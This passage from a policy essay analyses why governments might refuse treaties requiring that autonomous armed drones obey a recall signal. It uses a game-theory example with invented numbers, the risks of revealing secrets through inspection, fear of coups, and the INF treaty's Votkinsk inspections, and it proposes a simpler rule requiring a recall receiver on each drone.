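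An interest in control is harder to detect, because it would show mostly in what a government does with its own weapons. China's insistence that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time may be sincere, but a government seeking freedom of action could propose the same rule as long as nobody enforced it. Evidence that the PLA had rejected a useful weapon because commanders couldn't recall it would help distinguish the two motives. Russia's use of the V2U suggests that, at the front, it values the ability to recall a drone less than having one that jamming can't stop.

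### Why a government that wants control might still refuse rules

If Xi wants every Chinese drone to obey a recall signal, he can order it without a treaty. A treaty would also restrict his rivals, which he would probably welcome, but it would make it harder for him to change his mind and might let foreigners check what he had done.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead two governments to refuse a rule they both like. Suppose two rivals each value being able to recall their own drones at 2 points. Drones that can't be recalled need no link, so they keep fighting when the enemy jams them. A side that has them gains 3 points against an enemy that doesn't, and the enemy loses 3.

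Each side gets 2 if both keep recall and 0 if both give it up. If only one gives it up, that side gets 3 and the other gets −1. Each side therefore does better by giving up recall, whatever the other does. An enforceable treaty to keep it would leave each side 2 points better off than if both gave it up.

To enforce the treaty, each side would have to inspect the other's drones. But the ability to recall a drone depends partly on software, which a government could change as soon as the inspectors left. The inspectors might also learn how the recall signal works, which could help their own side jam or fake it. If each government lost more than 2 points from the secrets revealed by inspection, both would refuse the treaty, even though both would still want everyone's drones to be recallable.

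Fear of a coup makes inspection riskier for a ruler, because a plotter would want to know who can stop the armed drones in the capital, and with which codes. The ruler with the strongest reason to control his weapons may therefore also have the strongest reason to hide how he does it. So a refusal to accept inspection doesn't count against the idea that regime security favours human control. It doesn't support the idea either, since the United States also refuses binding rules, and its leaders don't have to worry about a military coup.

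Authoritarian governments accept some kinds of inspection. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union let American inspectors live next to a missile factory in Votkinsk and check what left it. The inspectors could measure a missile without learning how to defeat it, but it is much harder to inspect a drone's software without learning how to defeat the drone.

Some rules on autonomous weapons could work more like that. For example, states could require every long-range armed drone to carry a receiver for a recall signal. Inspectors could check for the receiver without reading any code, just as Ukrainians who opened captured V2Us could see that they lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. A government could still switch the receiver off in wartime, so the rule would guarantee less than a full inspection. But a government that wanted human control and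 refused a treaty only to protect its secrets should find such a rule fairly easy to accept. China's five criteria include no similar rule, and Russia would leave the matter to each state.
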